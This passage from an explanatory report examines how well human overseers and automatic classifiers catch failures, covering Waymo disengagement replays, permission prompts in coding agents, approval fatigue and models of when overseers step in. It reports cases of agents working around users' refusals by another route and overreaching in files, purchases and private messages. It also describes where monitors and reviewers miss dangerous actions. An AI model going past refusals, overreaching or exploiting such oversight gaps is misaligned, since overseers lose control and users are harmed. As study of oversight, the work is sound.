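4. They check again for contact. If there is any, they estimate how severe it would have been from the speed and angle of the impact and from what the car hit.

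Step 3 matters because other people react to what the car does. Suppose the software starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and drives on, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. If the simulated Waymo slows down while the car behind repeats its recorded movement, the two will collide in the simulator, although on a real road the driver behind would probably have slowed too.

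Waymo could have replayed the drives with its newest software, but it had already used lessons from the same disengagements to improve that software. Good results would have come partly from testing the software on cases already used to improve it.

Waymo's final totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. These are the same events as the 20 and 27 given earlier, but Waymo counted two of the actual contacts as simulated because the replay gave a more severe result. One actual contact happened during 65,000 driverless miles in 2019 and 2020, and all the others came from the 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators in 2019. Replays showed no contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements.

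If that last figure refers to the same drives, the 29 contacts are less than 0.1% of all disengagements. There must then have been more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles on average.

Precision was also below 0.1%, if a failure is defined as a case that would have ended in contact. But Waymo counted every switch-off, and says that only a tiny fraction had anything to do with safety, so this figure doesn't show how often operators were right when they sensed danger. For example, if 1% of 29,000 disengagements were for safety, and these included all 29 contacts, precision would be 10% among the safety-related takeovers and 0.1% overall.

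Contact is also a narrow standard. An operator would be right to take over from a car that was about to run a red light at an empty junction or pass a cyclist with a few centimetres to spare, even though the car would touch nobody in either case. Waymo looks for near misses when it analyses disengagements, but the 99.9% figure doesn't count them.

The replay also provides some information about sensitivity. Operators prevented 27 of 46 contacts, or 59%. In most of the other 19, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, so it would be unfair to blame the operators for them. The replay can't find failures that ended without either contact or a disengagement, because it starts only from disengagements.

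All these results depend on the models of other road users, which Waymo based on recordings of human collisions and near-collisions. Each simulated person has only one fixed response, so a single assumption can decide the outcome. In one replay, a car was coming towards the Waymo on the wrong side of the road at night. Waymo assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not swerve, so the simulation ended in a crash that an alert driver might have avoided.

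Errors among the "no contact" results could matter most because there are so many such results. If one in 1,000 of those 29,000 disengagements would have ended in contact, correcting the errors would double the number of simulated contacts. The true error rate may be much lower, since most disengagements probably happened in quiet traffic. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that their method is informative but not definitive, and suggest giving each outcome a probability instead.

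Waymo's published safety figures have since moved away from this method. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's first million miles without a specialist on board, in which its cars had 20 actual contacts and no reported injuries. Waymo still uses replays of test drives, along with other evidence, to judge new software before release. By 2025 it was assessing its safety through crash rates, which don't require guessing what an absent operator would have prevented.

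Crash rates are also an imperfect measure of safety. Favaro and colleagues point out that Waymo records even trivial contacts, while about 60% of human drivers' crashes that only damage property are never reported to the police. Serious crashes are better reported, but they are so rare that even millions of miles of driving include few.

### Cars whose drivers must supervise

California's disengagement reports never covered systems that require constant human supervision, such as Tesla's FSD, because the rules apply only to cars designed to do the whole driving task themselves. Information about takeovers in supervised systems has to come from other sources.

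Tesla owners have logged their drives on a volunteer website, the FSD Community Tracker, and marked the takeovers they considered critical. These logs can show what worries drivers and whether a new software version feels worse to them. They're a poor basis for a failure rate, because the drivers choose whether to take part, judge their own takeovers and can't report failures they didn't notice.

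Recordings from instrumented cars, such as those Wang and Zhou analysed, capture takeovers whether or not the driver reports them, but researchers still have to infer the reason for each one. A ride service with safety monitors, such as Tesla's in Austin, could ask the monitors for their reasons immediately after each takeover.

### Cautious drivers and public data

Waymo defends cautious takeovers on the grounds that they make testing safer. An operator who waits to see whether the car will brake puts other people at risk. Even a needless takeover is useful to the company, which adds each disengagement to a library of situations for testing later software.

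Publicly ranking companies by disengagements discourages this caution, because a company can improve its figure either by improving its software or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. The DMV had a similar concern when it said that the new data should reflect performance rather than "conservative safety practices". Other opponents have criticized the quality of the data. R Street Institute's *Skepticism of driverless car hype is warranted* quotes the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to describe their view of California's requirements.

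Critics of the industry have wanted more disclosure. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, argued years ago that the annual reports were "critical" to understanding the technology and that a standard form would make companies easier to compare. The DMV now says the reports were never designed for such comparisons. In 2024 California's governor vetoed AB 3061, a bill that would have extended disengagement reporting to commercial service.

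*San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025) made the most detailed case for keeping disengagement figures. SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency, wanted the DMV to require reporting of disengagement rates alongside rates of collisions, injuries, deaths and stranded vehicles. It asked for the same reporting in testing and in commercial service, with mileage broken down by place, road type and time of day. It also wanted the DMV to publish all the data it receives.

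Crashes are too rare to show much about a self-driving car's safety early in testing. A company can apply to test most cars without a driver after 50,000 supervised miles. Passenger cars in the United States had about 4.4 crashes per million miles in 2018, according to Song and colleagues, so an average human driver would have about 0.2 crashes in that distance. A test car could have several times that crash rate and still finish the 50,000 miles without a crash. Takeovers are common enough to provide some evidence at that stage, even if most turn out to be needless.

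The new rules meet some of these demands. Companies must report their mileage every month, and they must now report system failures in commercial service too. But outsiders will no longer be able to check how a company separates failures from precautions, because they will see only the takeovers it classes as failures. A public log of all safety-related takeovers, with the company's reason for each, would let researchers apply their own standard.

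Besides publication, SFCTA proposed that the DMV set standards for disengagements, among other measures, and take enforcement action against any company that exceeded them. A company close to the limit would then have a strong reason to discourage its test drivers from taking over, and drivers would be most likely to comply when they were unsure whether the car was about to fail.

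## How reliable are people's approvals of AI agents' actions?

A programmer who supervises a coding agent has an easier job than a safety driver in one respect, because the agent can stop before a risky action and wait for an answer, while the driver has to notice trouble without any cue. The answers are good evidence about the agent only if people read what they approve.

### What the log records

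According to Anthropic's guide to permissions, a typical prompt in Claude Code's manual mode shows a short description such as "Run the test suite", the command itself and four options. The user can approve the command once, approve it and all similar commands from then on, approve it and hand later decisions to an automatic checker, or refuse. If the user adds a comment to a refusal, the agent receives it as the reason and keeps working. A refusal without a comment usually stops the agent.

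Companies can export a log of these answers. Anthropic's monitoring guide lists fields including the tool, the decision ("accept" or "reject") and where the decision came from, but no field for the reason. Closing the prompt without answering counts as a rejection, although the log marks it as a dismissal. Older versions of the software also logged some technical failures of the prompt as rejections by the user.

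Many actions are accepted without a person reading them. When a user of the command-line version picks "don't ask again", the log records only that choice as the user's decision. It records later commands that match the resulting rule as automatic decisions, in the same category as tools that never need permission. An analyst who counted every accepted action as a human approval could therefore count one choice hundreds of times.

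An interruption happens when the user stops the agent while it is working. It is the closest equivalent to a driver taking the wheel, and the analyst has to work out which of the agent's recent steps, if any, prompted it.

Even when a person refuses an agent's request, it can be unclear what they are ruling out. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners. After one of them had refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. They may have meant "don't run this command" or "don't attempt this at all". The same practitioner had once approved an action expecting one result, but the agent did something else.

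### One dangerous command per tester

The clearest measurement of missed failures comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode, its automatic checker, would become the default for most individual and team plans. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

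Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action. The published totals are enough to calculate the figures for all four combinations.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' sensitivity was 13.6% (95% interval about 12% to 16%), compared with 89% for the classifier. Requiring both to approve a command before it could run would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. Testers were a particularly weak backup where the classifier failed, catching only 5% of the commands it allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

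Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, is a likely cause. But each tester saw only one planted dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands near the start.

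People might catch more dangerous commands in their own projects. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that no command could do real damage. In a survey of 107 practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, and several interviewees said they paid less attention when the agent ran in an isolated environment. Other features of the experiment should have made the task easier. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and a clearly dangerous command is easier to spot than a plausible one that goes slightly too far. Sensitivity in practice could be higher or lower than 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times as high to match the classifier.

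More seriously, the experiment didn't measure needless denials. A tester who refused every command or a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate *d′* or tell how much of the difference comes from ability and how much from a higher threshold for refusing.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement promoting that product. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely, but pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

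The company's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these are shares of flagged sessions, auto mode's share would look lower if the safety systems flagged more minor problems in that mode, even if severe harm were equally common in both. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

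### Why an approval rate is not an error rate

In production, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but it could equally mean that 97% of the commands are fine. The table shows three invented sets of 10,000 prompts, each with 300 denials. In the second and third, users catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did.

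| | Dangerous commands | Justified denials | Needless denials | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect users | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak users, few dangers | 100 | 14 | 286 | 86 |
| Weak users, many dangers | 2,206 | 300 | 0 | 1,906 |

At that sensitivity, a 3% denial rate is compatible with any failure rate from zero to about 22%. The experiment rules out the first row only if real users behave like the testers.

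Anthropic compares the 97% with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude Code presents them for approval. The rejections show that users are willing to refuse the agent, but they are weaker evidence that users neglect permission prompts, because a plan can be harmless and still not be what the user wants. Many plans probably fail the better-action standard, while most single commands pass all three.

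The approval rate also leaves out actions that users have chosen not to be asked about. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program run through an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

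In March 2026, Anthropic had put the approval rate at 93%. If the company measured both figures in the same way, the share of prompts that users denied fell by more than half in five months. Better agents and less attentive users could each explain the drop. The spread of allow-rules should have raised the share, since people tend to write rules for commands they trust, which leaves the more doubtful ones in the prompts.

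### A study that measured both errors

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran an experiment that yields both a miss rate and a false-alarm rate. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

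One group decided on every action. A second group decided on only ten, including all seven that overreached, because a language model had already allowed the other eight. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Every action | Model chooses what to ask | User-written rules |
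|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The group that decided on every action denied 59.6% of the overreaching actions (its sensitivity) and completed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so it needlessly denied about 6%. These rates give a *d′* of about 1.8. About 87% of the group's denials were justified, a share that was high because seven of every 18 actions were overreaching. If only one action in 100 were overreaching and the error rates stayed the same, about 9% of denials would be justified.

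User-written rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and still had to make most of the decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and "allow" rules let through only 15. The few "never" rules also blocked 11 necessary actions.

The rules group's 67% approval rate isn't directly comparable with the others, because participants who chose "never" for a category got no prompts about it. That can't explain the whole gap, because 60% of all overreach in the rules group went ahead when actions settled automatically by rules are included, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Yan's study can't identify the cause. Writing rules may have made people feel protected, but participants reported similar levels of control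 in all three groups. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment ended, though the gap was slightly larger among those assigned at random.

In the second group, the model flagged every overreaching action, but 46% of them still happened because it left the decision to a person. Anthropic's auto mode normally blocks a flagged action and lets the agent look for another way, so stopping the action doesn't depend on somebody reading a prompt.

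Some of the 133 approvals were probably not mistakes. Nobody had asked the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, but 88% of the first group approved the call, perhaps because it seemed helpful. Only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. People evidently judged the consequences as well as the original instructions. A person who reads a prompt and welcomes the idea has authorised it, so the 59.6% figure may understate how often people stop actions they don't want. But participants in the rules group approved 24 of 56 overreaching actions that matched an example they had answered "never" to just before the simulation.

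Yan's first group caught more than four times the share of failures that Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that overreach was common enough to keep people alert. Another is that the prompts described each action in plain language, with the recipient, data or amount involved, which a shell command often hides. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent ran with automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what its code will do, so even a careful reader can't catch the problem without opening the file.

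Those reports can't provide a miss rate, because nobody reports an approval that goes well, and some victims never learn what happened. They do show that training overseers to pay attention can raise sensitivity only as far as the prompt allows.

### Testing a classifier on dangers that people noticed

If people miss most dangerous commands, a test set built from their denials will be incomplete. For example, the 52 "overeager" actions in Anthropic's March 2026 test of auto mode omit any danger that nobody denied or flagged.

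The classifier let through 17% of the 52 overeager actions, or about nine. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The test also shows how changing a threshold trades misses against false alarms. The quick first stage, told to block when in doubt, missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but stopped 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a second stage, which reasons about the actions the first flagged, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

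The August experiment suggests how the missing cases might affect the result. The classifier missed six (4%) of the 143 dangerous commands that testers blocked, but 11% of all 1,053 commands. A test set containing only the commands people caught would therefore have understated the classifier's miss rate by more than half. This is verification bias, which arises when analysts check mainly the cases with a takeover. The March set may suffer less from it, because somebody found part of the set by looking back through sessions.

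The August test was also probably easier than the March one. In most of the March misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without meaning that the agent could overwrite the project's history. Nobody had asked for anything like the commands planted in August, which may be why the classifier missed only 11% of them. The March figure may therefore be the better guide to real overreach, despite its small sample.

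Anthropic said in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. The later experiment suggests that few people do this, but the company still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Interruptions that were not about a failure

Approvals can hide failures that users missed, and interruptions can make an agent look worse than it is. Claude Code users interrupt more often as they gain experience, rising from 5% to about 9% of turns, but Anthropic's February 2026 study suggests that many of these interruptions don't mark mistakes. Some users had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements, and another 17% stopped the agent because it was slow, hanging or doing too much.

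The first three reasons account for 19% of interruptions, so at most 81% were responses to a failure. If slowness doesn't count as a failure, the limit drops to 64%. Precision could be far lower, since the largest group mixes corrections with context the user hadn't supplied, and about a third of interruptions fall outside the five listed reasons. Privacy rules also prevented the researchers from manually checking Claude's sorting against the underlying sessions.

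The study doesn't break down the reasons by experience, so we can't tell whether experienced users' additional interruptions are better justified than newcomers' interruptions. Claude Code's default settings at the time required new users to approve each action, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups. Users who stayed for 750 sessions may also have differed from other newcomers from the start.

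Similar doubts apply to the fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session among Anthropic's employees. Better performance, less attention from users, or questions from the agent could have contributed. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If an agent asks which branches to delete, a person doesn't need to stop it from deleting the wrong ones. Anthropic hasn't reported whether these questions became more frequent between August and December 2025, so their share of the decline is unknown. Counting questions along with interventions would help a team compare versions of an agent, because a question can replace a takeover even if the agent understands the task no better.

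### Attention as a limited resource

Faced with large numbers of prompts, 48% of practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Because these are self-reports and respondents could choose more than one answer, the share who actually read carefully may be well below 48%.

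However, about 77% of them said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. If they do as they say, sensitivity is higher for an obvious deletion than for a harmful command that looks routine, so a single figure such as 13.6% depends on the mix of commands in the test.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer with limited attention to find how many actions an agent should send for review. Fixed rules and a language model scored 125 actions for risk, and those above a threshold went to the reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set capacity, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the best threshold sent 64% of actions for review and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when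 every action was sent.

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The levels also mean little for ordinary use, because Turan labeled two-thirds of the test actions dangerous. But a rougher calculation with Anthropic's August figures leads to the same conclusion. Suppose an agent produces 200 prompts in a session, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly, and the user catches 17% of dangers in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. On average, the user will catch 0.8 of the ten. If a filter automatically approves 150 of the prompts, including two dangerous ones, the user sees the other eight among the remaining 50 and catches about 1.4.

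In this example, the filter could let through up to five of the ten dangerous commands before the user would do better without it. This calculation assumes that the number of prompts caused the drop from 17% to 5%, which the experiment didn't establish. Even on that assumption, fewer prompts alone would achieve little, because the user would still miss more than eight in ten of the dangerous commands.

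Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The most relaxed reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while a cautious one called 45 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones. Where they disagree, some apparent errors come from applying a different standard of danger, and giving reviewers more rest or fewer prompts won't remove those errors.

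In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest watching for signs that an overseer's attention is failing, such as review times that shorten while approval rates stay the same, or that don't lengthen when the agent's work becomes more complex. Organisations could also plant known errors and count how many the overseer catches. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to score well. For example, an overseer who knows that short review times look bad can just wait before approving.

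Mitchell and colleagues also describe a risk, which they don't test, that poor approvals could affect later versions of an agent. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success in training, they will reward whatever a tired overseer finds easiest to approve, such as a confident summary or an oversimplified plan. Salerno and colleagues raise a related concern about tools that learn a user's permission preferences from past answers, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline. The 24 approvals in Yan's study would have trained such a tool to treat actions as wanted when people had just answered "never" to actions of that kind.

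## How can an overseer's decision to step in be modelled?

The calculations so far use one sensitivity and one false-alarm rate for each overseer, although people catch some kinds of failure more often than others. A model of the overseer replaces these two fixed rates with a formula for the probability of a takeover in a given situation. An engineer can then treat some takeovers as stronger evidence of failure than others.

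Models also let researchers simulate overseers. Training a robot under human supervision is slow and expensive, so researchers often compare training methods using a program that decides when to interrupt the robot. If the program steps in at different moments than a person would, the wrong method can look better.

Most of these models need a measure of how well a task is going. Robotics researchers use "value", the total reward a robot can expect from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less. *Q* is the value of taking a particular action in the current situation, and *V* is the value of the situation itself. Nobody knows the true values, so researchers usually train a neural network to estimate them.

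### Stepping in when an action is bad enough

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, simulated overseers with a threshold rule. At each step,

takeover probability = *p* if *Q*(overseer's action) − *Q*(system's action) > gap, and 1 − *p* otherwise.

They suggest a *p* close to 1, such as 0.95. A smaller gap describes an overseer who objects to smaller faults.

If a failure is an action that falls short by more than the gap, this overseer's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. With 100 failures in 10,000 cases, the overseer would make 95 justified takeovers and 495 needless ones, so precision would be 16%. Because *p* sets both error rates, the rule can't represent an overseer with 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity, like the one in the first table.

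The rule uses a separate reference to score both actions, so the simulated overseer can judge actions better than it can perform them. This is realistic because people can often see that a robot is doing badly without being able to do the task well themselves. But for the overseer to step in, its action still has to score higher than the robot's by more than the gap. If both actions are equally bad, the overseer usually doesn't step in, which is a missed failure under the better-action standard.

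Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may not fully represent real people, and also tested their method with a human operator. As a baseline, they simulated an overseer who steps in at random. That overseer's *J* is zero, so its takeovers contain no information about failures.

### Weighing the benefit against the effort

People are more likely to stop a robot that is moving quickly towards a glass jar than one moving towards a plastic jar. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, use this example to introduce a model with three ingredients: what the person would do, what the person expects the robot to do, and the effort of stepping in. The formula is

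takeover probability = Φ(*Q*(own action) − expected *Q*(robot's action) − *c*),

where *c* is the effort cost and Φ converts a number into a probability using the standard bell curve. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(−2) is about 2%. Statisticians call this a probit model. It uses the robot's expected action because a person supervising a moving robot usually has to decide before seeing what it does next.

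Suppose an overseer watches 10,000 cases, of which 100 are failures. In a failure, the overseer's own action is worth 3 points more than the action the overseer expects from the robot. In every other case, the two actions are worth the same. The table shows what happens as stepping in takes more effort.

| Effort cost *c* | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Needless takeovers | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
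| 1 | 98% | 15.9% | 1,571 | 2 |
| 2 | 84% | 2.3% | 225 | 16 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.1% | 13 | 50 |

Raising *c* from 1 to 3 removes almost all the needless takeovers, but the overseer then misses half of the failures. In signal detection theory, *c* is the threshold, and the 3-point difference between failures and other cases is the overseer's ability, *d′*. A stiff brake pedal or a permission prompt that requires a written reason would raise *c* without changing how well the overseer understands the system.

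The model assumes that people accurately predict what the robot will do. If the overseer instead thinks, in a failure, that there is an even chance the robot will act correctly, the expected difference falls from 3 points to 1.5. With *c* at 2, the overseer then misses 69 failures instead of 16, while needless takeovers stay at 225. If the overseer trusts the robot too little and wrongly expects a one-in-five chance of a 3-point mistake in every harmless case, needless takeovers rise from 225 to about 800.

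Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people who supervised a real robot arm as it tried to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The participants intervened about 30–40% of the time. The model predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds did, and better than always predicting no takeover. But the participants had first watched the robot make three attempts, which probably gave them a more accurate idea of its behaviour than many overseers have.

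The researchers chose the effort cost *c* in *MILE* rather than measuring human effort. For the simulations, they adjusted *c* and the amount of random variation, keeping takeovers below 30%. Their settings for *c* range from 3 to 150 because the tasks' values have different scales. For the real robot, they set *c* to 70 and the standard deviation of the random variation to 100. With those settings, the formula gives a 24% chance of a takeover even when the person's action is no better than what they expect from the robot.

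Korkmaz and Bıyık argue that inaction is informative because a person who chooses not to intervene must consider the robot's actions good enough. Their formula supports a weaker conclusion, since the overseer in the bottom row of the table doesn't intervene in half of all failures. How informative inaction is depends on *c* and on whether the person expected the right thing.

### Reacting to a lack of progress

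The threshold and probit models both assume that people react to the quality of the current action. *Q-OIL* found that people supervising a simulated robot arm reacted more to whether it had recently made progress. Its model is

takeover probability = α if *V*(now) − *V*(*k* steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise.

The robot has "stalled" if its value has fallen, or has risen by less than δ, over the last *k* steps. If stalling counts as failure, 1 − α is the miss rate and β is the false-alarm rate.

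Eight people each supervised a robot on three simulated tasks, giving 24 runs and about 200,000 transitions (single steps). The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to score the robot's behaviour. The quality of the robot's current action was almost the same at takeovers as at other moments, but progress was lower before takeovers than elsewhere for every participant and every task.

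The study's protocol may have contributed to this result, because participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. People asked to prevent damage might have reacted more to single dangerous actions.

The researchers then tested the model on data they had held back. People took over at 17.5% of the moments when the model predicted a takeover, and those moments included 60.6% of all takeovers. Predictions based on the quality of single actions did worse, at 11.4% and 44.9%. Random predictions were right 8.4% of the time, which is roughly how often people took over. If the model predicted a takeover whenever the robot had stalled, these figures imply the following breakdown of 10,000 moments.

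| | Stalled | Not stalled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 507 | 330 | 837 |
| No takeover | 2,391 | 6,772 | 9,163 |
| Total | 2,898 | 7,102 | 10,000 |

In this table α is 17.5% and β is 4.6%, so the miss rate at any one moment is 82.5%. The robot had stalled in about 61% of takeovers, but also in 26% of the moments without a takeover. Labelling every moment without a takeover as good behaviour would therefore include many stalls.

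The miss rate is much lower if each stall counts as one case. If a stall lasts ten steps and the person has an independent 17.5% chance of reacting at each, they will step in during 85% of such stalls. Real decisions aren't independent from step to step, because a person who is looking away at one step is probably still looking away at the next.

Stalling is also a narrow definition of failure. The reward in these tasks depends only on completing them, so a robot arm that knocks over a glass on its way to the target can still be making good progress. The model would classify a takeover at that point as needless.

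#### Ranking training methods

A simulated overseer can be useful without predicting individual takeovers, as long as it leads researchers to the right training method. To test this, researchers had four people supervise six training methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in total. They ranked the methods by final success rate and repeated the comparison with simulated overseers. The progress model produced the same ranking as the real people. The other simulated overseers produced different rankings. For example, a method that copies human corrections looked better when the overseer reacted to single bad actions.

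Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so a random ranking would be very unlikely to match perfectly. But the human ranking came from only four people and could change with another four. Two of the methods learned little in the time allowed, so their relative order means little. If two neighbouring methods swapped places, the rank correlation would fall from 1 to 0.94. A matching order also doesn't show that the success rates were similar.

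Together, the two experiments make the progress model a reasonable choice for comparing training methods on similar robot tasks, but they provide little evidence about drivers or programmers.

Simulated overseers also have to act after stepping in, and real people often acted poorly at this stage. By the reference policy's estimates, their corrections implied 3.2 times as many steps to finish the task as the best action would, compared with 1.9 times for full human demonstrations. In 30% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from its goal. The researchers therefore had their simulated overseers act through a partly trained policy that succeeded only 50–70% of the time.

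People who supervise AI agents on the web also react to stalls. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using such an agent for 400 tasks. Participants often stepped in when the agent was stuck or repeating itself. They also stepped in when it clicked the wrong thing or when they realised they hadn't fully stated what they wanted. The progress model would capture stalls better than the other reasons.

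### Errors that build up

Some takeovers come late because the overseer tolerates small errors until they add up. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, model this with a running total. The overseer takes over when

sum of errors over the last *w* steps > tolerance.

An attentive overseer has a low tolerance, while a distracted or very trusting one has a high tolerance. Suppose a car drifts slowly, adding an error of 0.1 at each step, and the overseer considers the total error over about the last 30 steps. An overseer with a tolerance of 1 takes over at the 11th step, and one with a tolerance of 2 takes over at the 21st. An overseer with a tolerance of 4 never reacts to this drift, because the total can't rise much above 3. A single error of 5 would make all three take over immediately.

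The overseer fails to prevent a crash if it happens before the total reaches the tolerance. A takeover is needless if the total passes the tolerance but the car would have recovered by itself. Raising the tolerance gives the car more time to recover, so it reduces needless takeovers but makes late ones more likely.

Zhu and colleagues also used human overseers in a driving simulator and asked them to rate each delay from 1 to 4. Level 1 meant a minor mistake, and level 4 meant the car had crashed or the overseer could no longer prevent a crash. The driver's takeover in the Tempe crash would count as level 4. The researchers raised the target tolerance during the experiment to imitate growing trust, but delays also occurred without this guidance. Sometimes the overseer saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the car would recover.

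Psychologists who study driving distinguish between a fixed threshold, where people respond once an error reaches a certain size, and an accumulator, where evidence of an error adds up over time until they respond. Goodridge, Billington and colleagues (2021) designed experiments to tell the two apart, including one in which the automation failed without warning (*Threshold versus Accumulator Frameworks of Manual Steering and Automation Takeover Initiation*). Earlier research reviewed by Wang and Zhou favours accumulation as an explanation of when drivers take over.

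*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* found that drivers reacted later to milder failures, as an accumulator model would predict, but still had more time to spare before leaving the road. A listening task delayed them further. In the model by Zhu and colleagues, this task would correspond to a higher tolerance.

Wang and Zhou also tested whether drivers take over when a car drives differently from how a person would. They fitted a formula for human braking to 822 cases in which the driver had taken over and kept following the same vehicle. They then used it to simulate how a human would have driven during one second of the assisted driving beforehand. Takeovers were more likely when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the remaining distance, than the simulated driver. This fits the probit model's idea that people compare the system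 with themselves, although the test compares a second of driving rather than a single action.

### Trust, differences between people and fatigue

The basic threshold, probit and progress models use fixed settings, so the simulated overseer doesn't learn to trust a system that performs well. Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, built a model in which trust changes from one event to the next. If *b* is the driver's belief that the car will cope, then

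probability of leaving the car alone = *S*(*b* × reward for success + (1 − *b*) × reward for failure),

where *S* is the logistic function, another way to turn a number into a probability. It equals 50% at zero. Higher trust raises *b*. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the researchers set the rewards at 3 for success and −9 for failure. A driver who is 60% sure that the car will cope then takes over 86% of the time, and one who is 90% sure takes over only 14% of the time.

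In one study, 100 people each watched nine simulated driving events and said whether they would take over. The model fitted their answers better when it included trust, with a log-likelihood of −359 instead of −447 (closer to zero is better). Trust tended to rise when people left the car alone and saw it handle the event.

For ethical reasons, the videos never showed a crash or near-crash, so every takeover in the study was needless if failure means harm. The study found that trust reduces needless takeovers, but it couldn't measure how many more failures a trusting driver would miss.

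People also differ in how they supervise. Guo and colleagues sorted their participants into four groups. Some almost never stepped in, some stepped in late and finished the task themselves, some often took turns with the agent, and some made brief corrections and handed control back. Models tuned to one group generally predicted that group's takeovers best. The exception was the people who finished tasks themselves, for whom the researchers had only 11 takeover steps.

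Even so, predicting individual takeovers was hard. The best general model had an F1 score of 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of predicted takeovers that happened with the share of actual takeovers that were predicted. Predicting a takeover at every step would have scored 0.26. The best model classified 85.3% of steps correctly, the same as always predicting no takeover. The researchers left out the people who almost never stepped in, because their data contained no takeovers to predict. A model trained on such data can't distinguish a satisfied overseer from one who isn't watching.

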